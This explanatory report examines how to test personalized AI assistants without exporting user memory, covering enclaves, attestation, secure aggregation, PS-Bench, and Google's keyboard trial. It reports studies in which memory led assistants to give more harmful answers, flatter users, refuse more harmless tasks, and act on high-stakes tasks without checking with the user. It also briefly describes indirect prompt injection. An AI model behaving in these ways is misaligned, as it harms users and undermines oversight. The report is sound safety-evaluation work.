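# Federated and On-Device Evaluation of Personalized AI Models Without Exporting User Memory

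## Personalized AI models and why outsiders cannot simply test them

Federated and on-device evaluation methods test AI models that have adapted to a particular person or organization. The test runs where the adapted model is, which may be a phone, a sealed server in the cloud or a company's own systems, and only scores or totals come back. Most systems now in use measure product quality, such as how well a keyboard or voice recorder works for people whose data the company has promised not to read. It is a newer and harder question whether the same methods could support a judgement about safety.

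OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the assistant draw on all of a user's past conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*). Before that, someone who tested a released model tested more or less what everybody used. Now each person uses the released model, called the base model, plus whatever information has accumulated about them. This information is a form of adapted state, which is anything that makes one user's or customer's copy of a model behave differently from the base model. The base model together with one user's adapted state is an instance. A million users of one assistant share one base model but have up to a million different instances, and a safety test of the base model, strictly speaking, describes only the instances with nothing stored. This complicates the work of an assessor, a person or body outside the product team that must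 judge whether a deployed model is safe enough.

### How copies of one model come apart

A language model reads the text in its context window and produces an answer, but on its own it retains nothing between requests. Rijo describes the software loop that engineers build around the model to give it memory. The software picks out useful information from a conversation and saves it to a file or database. When a new task begins, the software searches that store and copies the best matches into the context window. It also occasionally merges or replaces stale entries. If a user mentioned in March that she takes blood thinners and asks about painkillers in June, the model may read the March note before it reads her question. If her neighbor asks the same question in the same words, the same model answers without that note.

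Personal data can have this effect even when nobody chose to save anything. Siri AI, which Apple released with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*), works from an index of what is already on the phone. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, describes Apple's June demonstration, in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri searched the presenter's messages, found a mention of coconut cookies and put the recipe in the invitation. An index like this changes every time an email arrives, so other people write part of a user's adapted state, and some of them may mean harm. Sullivan also describes indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside a message or web page as the user's own command.

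The third kind of adapted state is locally trained weights, which are the numbers inside a model that training sets. A phone or a customer's server can keep training them, or train a small add-on, using local examples such as a user's corrections to keyboard suggestions. The resulting changes are harder to inspect than a stored memory. A user can open a note and delete it, but a change in weights is spread over many numbers that a reader can't interpret, and usually the only practical way to find out what it did is to run the model.

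Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* gives one measurement of how much stored notes can help a model. In an internal test of agentic search, in which a model uses tools to work through a long, multi-step search task, combining a memory tool with context editing raised performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing, which clears old tool results out of the context window and has little to do with memory in the everyday sense, raised it by 29% alone. Adding memory to an agent that already had context editing therefore improved performance by about 8% (from 129 to 139, with the baseline set at 100). The caption on Rijo's article credits the entire 39% to memory, although the text underneath gives the split correctly.

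Anthropic gave no figure for the memory tool without context editing, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of memory. The notes were also an agent's working notes on a search task, not facts about a person, and the task wasn't dangerous. The result still matters modestly to an assessor. If a developer reports that a base model falls just short of a worrying level of skill, an agent that has accumulated useful notes might reach that level. The notes also keep accumulating. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises agents that learn from every session and share what they have learned with each other.

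### Where the adapted state sits in 2026

Sun and Guzzo (2026), writing for TikTok in *Private AI*, explain that powerful models run on server-class hardware, which typically means that the company processing a user's prompts and context must be able to see them. An ordinary cloud AI provider could therefore technically load a real user's memories and run a safety test on the resulting personalized model, although law, contract or its own privacy promises may forbid it.

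When a request is too complex for a phone, Apple sends it to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple (2026) states that these servers neither store personal data nor make it accessible to Apple or anyone else. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists stateless computation among its requirements, which means that nothing about the user remains once the request is finished. An instance of Siri in Apple's cloud therefore exists only for the length of one request, leaving nothing on the server to test afterwards.

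Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, worked the same way when it launched. In the technical brief Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company even listed this forgetfulness as a safeguard, on the reasoning that attackers cannot reach past data if the system has thrown it away. In September 2026 Google announced that it would add a persistent memory layer, in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). The mechanism, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, explains it, goes like this:

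1. Google's servers hold each user's stored context in dedicated, encrypted storage. The keys exist only on the user's own devices.
2. When a model needs the context, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter.
3. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts the store again.

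This architecture is a plan, and Google presents its scenarios, such as looking at assembly instructions through smart glasses and returning to them on a laptop, as examples of what it could do, not as current features. Google has shipped the platform without the memory. Google's *Private AI Compute* introduced the platform with two features on Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which makes suggestions from the user's own data, and summaries in the Recorder app.

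Google introduced Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal, on 7 October 2026. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe a protected virtual machine, in effect a small separate computer inside the phone. Google designed it to keep personal data safe even if an attacker has taken over the whole operating system. It can hold databases of personal context, models, and agents that use both. An assistant could look up the user's appointments and summarize them entirely inside the virtual machine, with outbound controls that let only the final answer leave. The protected database already has a working reference version, built on Android's AppSearch, but running a foundation model inside the virtual machine depends on what Ang and Jiang call future integrations.

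Rivals may follow. *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports signs of an Apple-style system in Samsung's beta software, though Samsung has not announced it. *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context* (Levytam, 2026) reports code for a Siri memory covering relationships, routines and health, with key parts of the infrastructure unfinished. Beta code is weak evidence about finished products, and either system could change or disappear before release.

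Companies that buy AI services have a different arrangement. A tenant is an organization whose users share a separate, walled-off deployment of a model. With the memory tool in Anthropic's test, the memory files stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Claude requests a file operation, the customer's application carries it out, and the customer decides where the data is stored and for how long. The tool has been available in public beta since September 2025. The Canadian developer Cohere aims to protect data while the model is processing it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports Cohere's assurance that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see data in its single-tenant product. Cohere's announcement is about processing prompts, not memory specifically, but a retrieved memory is part of the prompt when the model reads it. Cohere also plans to publish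 the full serving software so that independent auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data.

### What follows for testing

An assessor may want to know how Google's assistant behaves for people who have used it for a year. Under Google's memory plan, the company will have the base model and a great many encrypted memory files that it cannot open. It therefore could not run a central test on real instances, and neither could a regulator who ordered it to hand over the files. The same is true when memory files are on a customer's own servers or an index never leaves a phone.

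This blindness is a design choice. Google writes the software that runs in the enclave and much of the software on the phone, and a later version could handle the data differently. The public record of server software is meant to let outsiders notice such a change. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, questions whether server-side enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), really solve the privacy problem. Apple does not rely on the technology alone and adds its own defenses against attackers with privileged access to the machine. But a flaw in an enclave would not help an honest assessor, and it would expose users to whoever exploited it.

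An assessor then has roughly four options. The easiest is to test the base model and hope that the result also holds for personalized versions. Anyone can repeat such a test, and it may be good enough for many questions, but it doesn't check whether personalization changes the result.

Researchers can also invent users. They write a fictional history, load it as memory and compare the model's answers with and without it. The PS-Bench study used this method to look for safety changes caused by memory. The method puts nobody's privacy at risk and lets the researcher control every detail, but it is less realistic. A fictional person tends to have a few dozen tidy facts, while a real person has years of contradictory mail, much of it from strangers.

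Alternatively, the assessor can ask real people to hand over the memory their assistants have stored. This counts as export, because adapted state leaves the user's control in a form that the provider or an assessor can read. Companies already ask users for data. iOS 27, for example, has an opt-in setting for sharing data to improve Apple's models, which AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) describes as consent to training. Apple's request is for product purposes, but a safety team could make a similar one for testing. The volunteers would not be representative of all users, since somebody using an assistant to plan a fraud is unlikely to volunteer. Volunteers' inboxes also contain messages from friends who have not agreed to share them.

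The remaining option is to leave the memory where it is and send the test to it.

### How a test can travel and the data stay put

Federated evaluation means running a test separately on many devices or sites and sending back only results. Suppose an assessor has twenty questions. Each phone puts them to its own assistant, a grader marks the answers, and the phone returns "17 out of 20". The grader is whatever decides if an answer counts as a success: a person, a fixed rule, or another model. Better still, the phone can run the questions twice, once with the user's memory switched on and once with it off. If the scores are 15 and 17, the paired difference is minus 2, and that number is about the memory alone, since everything else was the same. (Chance still matters, because models can answer the same question differently on different tries.)

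Existing products only partly support this test. Rijo notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a temporary mode that neither reads nor writes memory, which would work for the second run. The first run needs a mode that reads memory without writing to it. Otherwise the assistant may save twenty strange questions about, say, poisons as facts about its user, and the test would alter the memory it is meant to evaluate.

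Even a bare score can be sensitive. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the sum of many devices' reports without seeing any individual report. For example, three phones might have 4, 7 and 2 failures. Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its report and the other subtracts. If the first and second phones share 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 31, the phones send 74, −12 and −49. These figures hide the individual counts but add up to 13, the true total. Real systems use far larger random numbers and have to handle phones that drop out partway through. The method cannot check whether each phone reported its true count.

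A total can also reveal one person's data if an observer knows everyone else's contribution. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one participant's data were changed or left out. Systems usually achieve this by adding a small random error. Suppose 412 phones out of 10,000 report a failure and the server publishes 409. An observer who knew the results of the other 9,999 phones still could not work out the last one, because 409 would have been nearly as likely if the true count had been 411. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. A smaller epsilon means more privacy but usually more random error, so the assessor gets a less precise answer. The protection also depends on the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee covers. It might be one upload, one user, one user in one week, or one tenant. A guarantee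 that covers only a single upload gives little protection to someone whose phone uploads every day.

Some tests need a grader too large for a phone, but it can run inside an enclave on a server. For example, a grading program in an enclave could read a diary entry and the assistant's summary of it, then output the word "pass". An engineer who copied the machine's memory during grading should get only scrambled data. In the AMD technology that Google uses, the server splits its memory into encrypted segments, and only the virtual machine that owns a segment can read it, so the underlying operating system cannot (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

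The user has to know that the remote machine is such an enclave and is running the right program. Remote attestation supplies signed evidence from the hardware of which software is running. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a journal app from the small company sol pbc checks this evidence. The app requests it from the server before sending any journal text. It checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA graphics chip, and it rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected values are built into the open source release on the user's device, so the company cannot secretly loosen the checks.

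Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is a good test or that the memory it read was genuine. It works best alongside a transparency log, a public, append-only record of software versions that anyone can check. Google publishes fingerprints of its Private AI Compute programs in such a log before they handle any traffic. An assessor who finds the attested fingerprint in the log can at least tell that it belongs to software Google has publicly acknowledged.

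Google already combines some of these pieces. Its 2025 brief describes a channel for usage statistics in which open source software inside enclaves processes individual records, and Google can see only anonymous statistics, such as differentially private totals. Tandon (2026) adds that the totals leave the enclave only if they meet conditions for anonymity. Google built this channel to learn how people use its products. To use it for safety testing, an assessor would need Google to accept a safety test as one of the permitted programs, and would receive only totals.

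### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

Whether totals are enough depends on the kind of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, such as how far it gets in breaking into a simulated company network with good tools and many attempts. A behavior test measures what the model tends to do in ordinary use, such as whether it flatters a user whose memory file shows a run of bad decisions.

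Totals are more useful for testing behavior than for testing dangerous capabilities. If 3% of instances give reckless medical advice, that figure is useful, and a federated count can provide it. With a dangerous capability, the concern may be a handful of instances, perhaps belonging to people who have spent months giving an agent notes on one subject, and an average over a million phones would hide them. Capability tests also take more effort. Finding the best a model can do requires repeated attempts and careful prompting, which is a lot to run on a phone overnight, and a low score may only reflect too few attempts or poor prompts.

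Memory also makes the two kinds of test harder to separate. An instance that has become more cautious because of its user's history may refuse the questions in a capability test and score zero, even though it could answer them. Memory can also raise a score. If a chemist's index contains a document with the answer, the chemist's assistant will pass a chemistry question that the base model fails, and the paired difference will show a gain in capability. This is a gain in the sense that the instance can now produce the answer. But the chemist already had the document, and an assessor who sees only the score cannot tell this case from one in which memory has made the model better at chemistry.

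## PS-Bench: testing invented users in a laboratory

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., January 2026) introduced PS-Bench, a large test that uses invented users to measure how memory affects an assistant's answers to harmful requests. The results gave early evidence that innocent memories can make an assistant less safe.

The memory contains only true, harmless facts about the invented user, but these can lead the model to assume a harmless reason for a harmful request. Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation. In one example, the user liked hiking, so the assistant took a request for dangerous instructions as a question about campfires and answered it.

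### How the test works

The ten personas come from LoCoMo, an existing dataset of long invented conversations spread over many sessions. The personas talk about hobbies, work, routines and plans. Guo and colleagues fed these histories to five memory systems (LD-Agent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU), each of which selects what to save and what to retrieve later. They ran each system with five base models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V3.2.

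The test has 750 harmful requests. Seven categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime, have 100 requests each, mostly from published safety benchmarks. The other 50 ask for private information. For each request, the memory system retrieves three memories, and the model answers once. The model also answers each request with the same prompt template but no information about the user. The paired difference is the gap between the two rates of harmful answers.

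An automatic grader marks an answer as harmful if it complies with the request and gives details that someone could act on. Two people checked 160 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them, and the grader's verdict matched the human verdict on 96.3%. That is reassuring, but the sample included only about 20 answers for each of the eight categories.

PS-Bench tests behavior. The model has the same weights in both runs and differs mostly in its willingness to answer, so the scores don't measure dangerous skills.

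### What memory did to the answers

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the eight categories and, with memory, over the ten personas.

| Base model | No memory | LD-Agent | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
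| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 28.7 |

All 25 combinations gave more harmful answers with memory than without. Guo and colleagues report increases of 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the baseline. The absolute increases range from 3.7 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini with Mem0) to 21.9 points (DeepSeek-V3.2 with LD-Agent). With GPT-4o, memory added 10 to 15 harmful answers per hundred requests.

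Adding memory also changed the models' safety ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the second safest of the five without memory and the least safe with LD-Agent. Its rate of harmful answers on self-harm rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system. Somebody who had picked DeepSeek over GPT-4o based on a test without memory would have chosen the less safe model for LD-Agent users. This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a base model's test results still hold once memory is added.

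Guo and colleagues also argue that memory design matters, and that Mem0 shows the smallest decline in safety because it stores more abstract memories. Their results are thin evidence that abstract memories are safer. Mem0 has the lowest rate for four of the five models, but on GPT-4o its rate is 27.1%, compared with 24.5% for A-Mem, one of the two systems they criticize for storing detailed episodes. Mem0's lead on the larger Qwen3 model also depends on the privacy category, where the personas' histories contained no private identifiers to leak. Without that category, A-Mem's rate is slightly lower, at 21.2% compared with 21.9% for Mem0.

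The results also depended on the number of memories retrieved, which was three in the main tests. GPT-4o-mini with LD-Agent gave harmful answers 25.1% of the time with one memory, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. Adding a written profile of the user to the three memories raised the rate to 33.6%. An assistant that loads a long profile into every conversation could therefore do worse than the main results suggest.

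One weakness in the design is that the baseline prompt has nothing in place of the memories, so some of the increase could come from having any extra text in the prompt. A third run with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate this effect from that of the memories' content.

### Why two users face different risks

A second experiment gives some evidence that the content of the memories matters. Guo and colleagues chose five themes: irritability, depression, disease, financial tightness and loneliness. For each theme, they picked the two personas it suited best and wrote five new harmless conversations for each, in which the theme kept coming up. The harmful requests stayed the same.

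Harm rose mainly where the theme of the memories matched the theme of the request. Memories of money trouble, for example, provide a justification for a financially dishonest request but little justification for an unrelated one. The overall harm rate hardly changed, rising from 28.6% to 29.2% for GPT-4o with LD-Agent after the new conversations, so an assessor who looked only at the average would have missed this effect.

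The experiment used two personas per theme, chosen because the theme suited them, so it can't fully separate the effect of a theme from the effect of the people who had it. But if the pattern is real, an average over invented users may understate the risk to real ones. PS-Bench pairs every request with every persona, so most pairings are mismatched, whereas real people tend to ask about what is already on their minds. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of mismatched requests and 40% of matched ones. If one pairing in ten matches, as might happen in a lab, the average is 13%. If half of a real user's harmful requests match that user's memories, the average for the same assistant is 25%.

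PS-Bench also has a harder set of 1,986 requests, which a language model wrote to fit each persona's life. With the larger Qwen3 model and MemOS, Deborah's assistant gave harmful answers to 41% of her requests and Evan's to 16% of his. Guo and colleagues connect this to Deborah's history of bereavement and her emotional reliance on the assistant, whereas Evan mostly discusses daily routines. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each persona got different requests, and Deborah's drew more harmful answers than Evan's even without memory (16% against 7%). Adding memory also raised the rate slightly more for James, another persona, than for Deborah. It is safer to conclude that rates varied a lot among only ten personas, and that nobody can yet predict from a user's history who will get the most harmful answers.

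### Newer models and contrary results

The five base models date from 2024 and 2025, and all are old by late-2026 standards. None of the newer studies repeats the full PS-Bench comparison on current models, but several address related questions.

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) found the opposite. The experiment used AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks that an AI agent must carry out in several steps with tools. Each request was preceded by a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and sometimes travels. DeepSeek 3.2's average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the biography, and to 29.2% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. But Claude Opus 4.5 also refused more harmless tasks, going from 28% without a biography to 38% with one and 46% when it included the health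 condition.

Both results could be right. A bland biography doesn't make a harmful request seem legitimate, which fits the finding about matching themes. But the theme may not explain the difference, because the experiments also vary in their tasks, their graders, and whether the user supplies the information or a memory system retrieves it. An assessor can't apply a standard correction for memory to a base model's score, because even the direction of the change depends on the setup.

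The most recent evidence, from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary requests. AI agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking. The agent then wrote its own memory note. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, where it should have checked with the user before acting. The table shows how often it acted without checking in 100 everyday scenarios. The rates were similar in 100 coding scenarios.

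| Model | No memory | With its own note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The effect nearly vanishes in Fable 5, so PS-Bench's figures may not hold for the newest models, but the problem may not be solved either. In another experiment, the notes came from users who complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With those notes in memory, Fable 5 wrongly identified flaws in 54% of sound arguments, while no model did so in more than 4% without memory. Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, on scenarios they had designed to expose failures.

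They also had a model judge the notes by reading them, and it rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But a note's breadth was a poor predictor of whether the assistant would act unsafely. Notes that the judge considered fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. An inspector allowed to read a user's memory file could therefore miss the problem, and would do better to run the assistant with the file loaded.

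*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested one possible remedy, which was to sort memories under headings such as health, work and finance instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, the best version reduced the influence of memories on unrelated questions by 8.8 percentage points on average. It barely changed how often the models agreed with a user's stored beliefs, which stayed near 95% on a test built to provoke such agreement. The paper didn't test harmful requests, and sorting may not help much with them. Sorting keeps a health memory out of a question about work, but the danger in PS-Bench came mainly from memories on the same subject as the request.

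### Invented memories and real ones

PS-Bench has large practical advantages for assessors. A lab can run it with one graphics processor and paid access to the bigger models. If a result looks odd, assessors can read the memories, the request and the answer, which is impossible when a phone returns only a score. Others can also reuse the test. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) lists the same 750 requests among its experiments, with a different automatic grader.

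A lab can also test a fix before any user sees it. Guo and colleagues had the model look for memories that might excuse a request and then write itself a warning. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, and the assistant's recall of facts about the user did not get worse. The new rate is below the model's 23.1% without memory, so part of the gain probably comes from the warning making the model more careful in general.

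The test covers ten invented people, so it can't show how many real users have memories like Deborah's. Two studies of donated ChatGPT data give a rough idea of what real memories contain. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 people, mainly in Europe and the United States. They found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, and psychological information, such as fears and goals, in 52% of entries. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request.

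In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied a larger collection of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They report that 41% of entries touched on health. Most of these recorded only an age, gender or occupation that the user had mentioned for context, and the same automatic classifier rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. The more telling figure is the 135 entries, about 2%, that recorded stigmatized matters such as mental illness or substance use.

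So memories of the sort that worried Guo and colleagues aren't rare outside the lab. But neither donation study tested whether those memories changed the assistant's answers or showed how often people with a given kind of memory make harmful requests on the same subject. Researchers would need both facts to turn PS-Bench's results into an estimate for real users.

A laboratory test can use real histories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, then loaded their histories into five models. The models gave advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the person when it was given a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations.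 Claude Sonnet 4 became 33 points more likely, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly.

Jain and colleagues also included a control that PS-Bench lacks, a run with unrelated conversations of the same length. The unrelated conversations alone raised over-agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini. For Gemini, the extra text may therefore explain some of the effect, but the content of the profile seems to explain most of it. This realism required exporting user data. The students had to let researchers collect their conversations, although they could delete anything they didn't want to share. The study also tested flattery, which is much easier to study with volunteers than harmful requests are.

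## Google's keyboard trial: measuring personalization on users' phones

Jain and colleagues could test real histories only because their students handed them over. In 2019, Google tested personalization without collecting users' typing histories, though for a far simpler product. Its Gboard keyboard predicts the next word as someone types, and Google wanted to know whether further training on one person's typing would improve that person's predictions. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes how phones ran the whole comparison themselves and reported only how much the score had changed.

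### Five steps on each phone

The model had 1.4 million parameters, or weights, and every phone began with the same base model. Each phone then did the following:

1. It split its stored typing by time, with the older 80% for training and the newest 20% for testing.
2. It scored the base model on the test portion, counting how often the predicted word was the one the user had typed.
3. It fine-tuned the model, which means that it continued the training, on the older portion.
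4. It scored the personalized model on the same test portion.
5. It uploaded the change in the metrics.

The typing and the new weights stayed on the phone. Splitting by time matters because a random split could put half of a conversation in the training portion and the other half in the test. With the time split, the phone checks whether last month's typing helps predict this week's. Using the same test words for both scores also matters because some people write in stock phrases and are easy to predict. Their predictability raises both scores, so it cancels out in the paired difference.

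*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the Google system that handed out such jobs. It could already score one shared model on data held back from training on the phones. Wang and colleagues added fine-tuning between two rounds of scoring, which gave them two scores per phone. A phone took a job only when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it dropped the job if any of that changed. An earlier Gboard project, described in *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), also required at least 2 GB of memory and restricted the languages. Google advised apps to cap the stored data and delete old entries, so a test like this covers recent typing, not a person's full history.

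These rules affect who ends up in the results. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese Gboard model that Google trained on phones with the older method. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a job, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of selection. A test needs each phone to complete only one job, so it might reach more phones than training did, but it would have the same bias. An assessor would want to know whether the missing users differ from the rest in the behavior under test.

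### The results

Wang and colleagues tried several fine-tuning settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights. The best one raised mean accuracy from 0.166 to 0.19, or from about one word in six to nearly one in five. With that setting, 47% of users gained at least 0.02, while the other 53% gained less, stayed level or got worse.

With the same personalization method but different training settings, mean accuracy fell by 0.019. An assessor who hears that a company "personalizes on the device" therefore learns very little about its effect on accuracy.

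The paper gives two counts of the phones that took part, over 300,000 and over 500,000. The difference hardly matters for the main result, because even with 300,000 phones, chance would typically move a figure like 47% by only about 0.1 percentage points. But an outside assessor can't recount the phones, so a discrepancy like this would need an explanation in a safety report.

### What an average hides

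Suppose ten phones try two settings. Every phone gains 0.02 under the first, while seven gain 0.05 and three lose 0.05 under the second. Both settings have a mean change of +0.02, so a company that collected only means couldn't tell them apart, even though the second makes the keyboard worse for three people in ten. A histogram of the paired differences, which counts how many phones fall into each range of gain or loss, would show the three phones that got worse.

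Each phone has to do the subtraction before the server pools anything. Say three phones score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with the base model, and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 after fine-tuning. A server that received the "before" and "after" scores in two separate piles would have the same three numbers in each, and it would look as if nothing had happened. In fact one user gained 0.10 and another lost 0.10. (Collecting such a histogram privately takes more than a simple secure sum.)

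Real data show the same pattern. In *Motley*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated personalization on public datasets divided by user. They fine-tuned a shared model for each test user and counted the users whose accuracy fell.

| Task | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Users made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 0.844 | 0.903 | 5.2% |
| Landmark photos | 0.564 | 0.773 | 5.6% |
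| Next word, Stack Overflow posts | 0.269 | 0.282 | 14% |
| Next word, TED talks in English and Spanish | 0.160 | 0.162 | 40% |

The mean rose every time, but personalization hurt more users in the two next-word tasks, the ones closest to Google's trial, than in the others. Wu and colleagues also found that the training setting with the best mean was not the one that hurt the fewest users, so a company that tunes for the average may unknowingly hurt more users than necessary.

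These losses were in next-word accuracy and harmed nobody. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that safety behavior can decline in the same hidden way, because a server without access to users' outputs can't measure how well each personalized model still follows its rules. They reviewed twelve benchmarks but did not measure a deployed system, so how often this happens is unknown. The phone does have the outputs, so it could do this scoring itself using the five steps.

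Chance alone can also produce a wide histogram. If each phone had 100 test words and fine-tuning changed ten of the outcomes at random, with a miss as likely to become a hit as the reverse, about 38% of phones would show a gain of 0.02 or more. Another 38% would show a loss at least that large, even though the model is no better or worse. Wu and colleagues saw this effect when they scored the same fine-tuned models on smaller test sets and the spread of results grew.

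Personalizing a model with the wrong person's data can help separate luck from a real effect. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this with product reviews in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. A second network read a few samples of a user's writing and produced a small add-on to the model's weights. In one configuration, the add-on improved the score for 87% of users. When the samples came from somebody else, 43% of users still scored better than with the shared model, though the mean score fell below the shared model's. An improved score is therefore weak evidence that the user's own data caused the improvement. On real phones, using another user's data would require exporting it, but an invented history like those in PS-Bench would work.

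### The gate

Wang and colleagues also proposed that each phone use its own result to choose a model. The phone would keep the personalized model if it beat the base model by enough, and otherwise discard it and continue using the base model. In the ten-phone example, the three phones where the personalized model did worse would keep the base model, and the mean gain across all ten would rise from 0.02 to 0.035.

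The gate protects the user without the phone reporting its decision to anyone, because the phone already has both scores and the decision affects only that user. Google would need reports from many phones to pick a sensible threshold or to learn how often phones reject their models.

Later work supports having a gate that checks each new version of the model before the phone accepts it. In simulations of speech recognition, Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that a model could drift badly over many rounds of training if the phone accepted every new version. However, Wu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning raised accuracy on a user's own data but lowered it on data drawn from all the test users. A gate that checks only the user's own recent typing would pass such a model, and the user would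 notice the weakness when starting a new job or typing in a new language.

Google's gate tested keyboard quality. A similar gate could test safety. The phone would put a fixed set of harmful requests to the assistant with and without its adapted state, and turn the adapted state off if the answers were worse with it. I expect two difficulties.

The test has to be short enough to run on a phone, so it can miss harmful behavior. An assistant that gives harmful answers to 5% of test requests would pass a 20-request test without a failure about 36% of the time. The threshold is also hard to set. Guo and colleagues found more harmful answers with memory in every combination they tried, so a gate that tolerated no increase might turn memory off for many people. An assessor would also need to know how often phones rejected their adapted state, which does require the phones to send a report.

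### Typing comes with its own answers

Predictions in the keyboard trial were unusually easy to grade. The phone could compare each prediction with the word the user typed next, so it needed no human or second model to mark it. A person's stored typing doesn't provide the correct answer for harder tasks, such as judging whether a reply about medication was safe.

Because the user's own text is the answer key, a higher score also means a closer match to the user, whatever they type. If someone often types abuse, a model that has learned to suggest abuse scores better, and the change appears in the histogram as a gain.

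Even for ordinary writing, the choice of metric can reverse the result. Augenstein and colleagues tuned a model to use samples of a person's writing in its prompt, then had it write Reddit posts. In one configuration, 99% of users did better than with the non-personalized model when the metric was how much probability the model gave to the words the person had actually written. Only 3% did better when the metric was how many words the model's own post shared with the real one. A gate would therefore have accepted nearly every instance under the first metric and rejected nearly every one under the second.

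Wang and colleagues do not describe adding noise to the metric reports. A change in accuracy reveals much less about a user than the text they typed, but without noise the reports have no differential privacy guarantee.

### Larger models on newer phones

Phones can now run language models with billions of parameters, but they mostly aren't used to train them. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes personal agents as still largely cloud-based, with the phone mainly running a finished model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) notes that the models on today's phones have the same weights for every user and are personalized by putting user data in the prompt.

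If an assistant's personalization is stored as text, the phone can skip the training step, so the test should require much less computation. But a modern assistant's answers are longer and harder to grade than a single predicted word.

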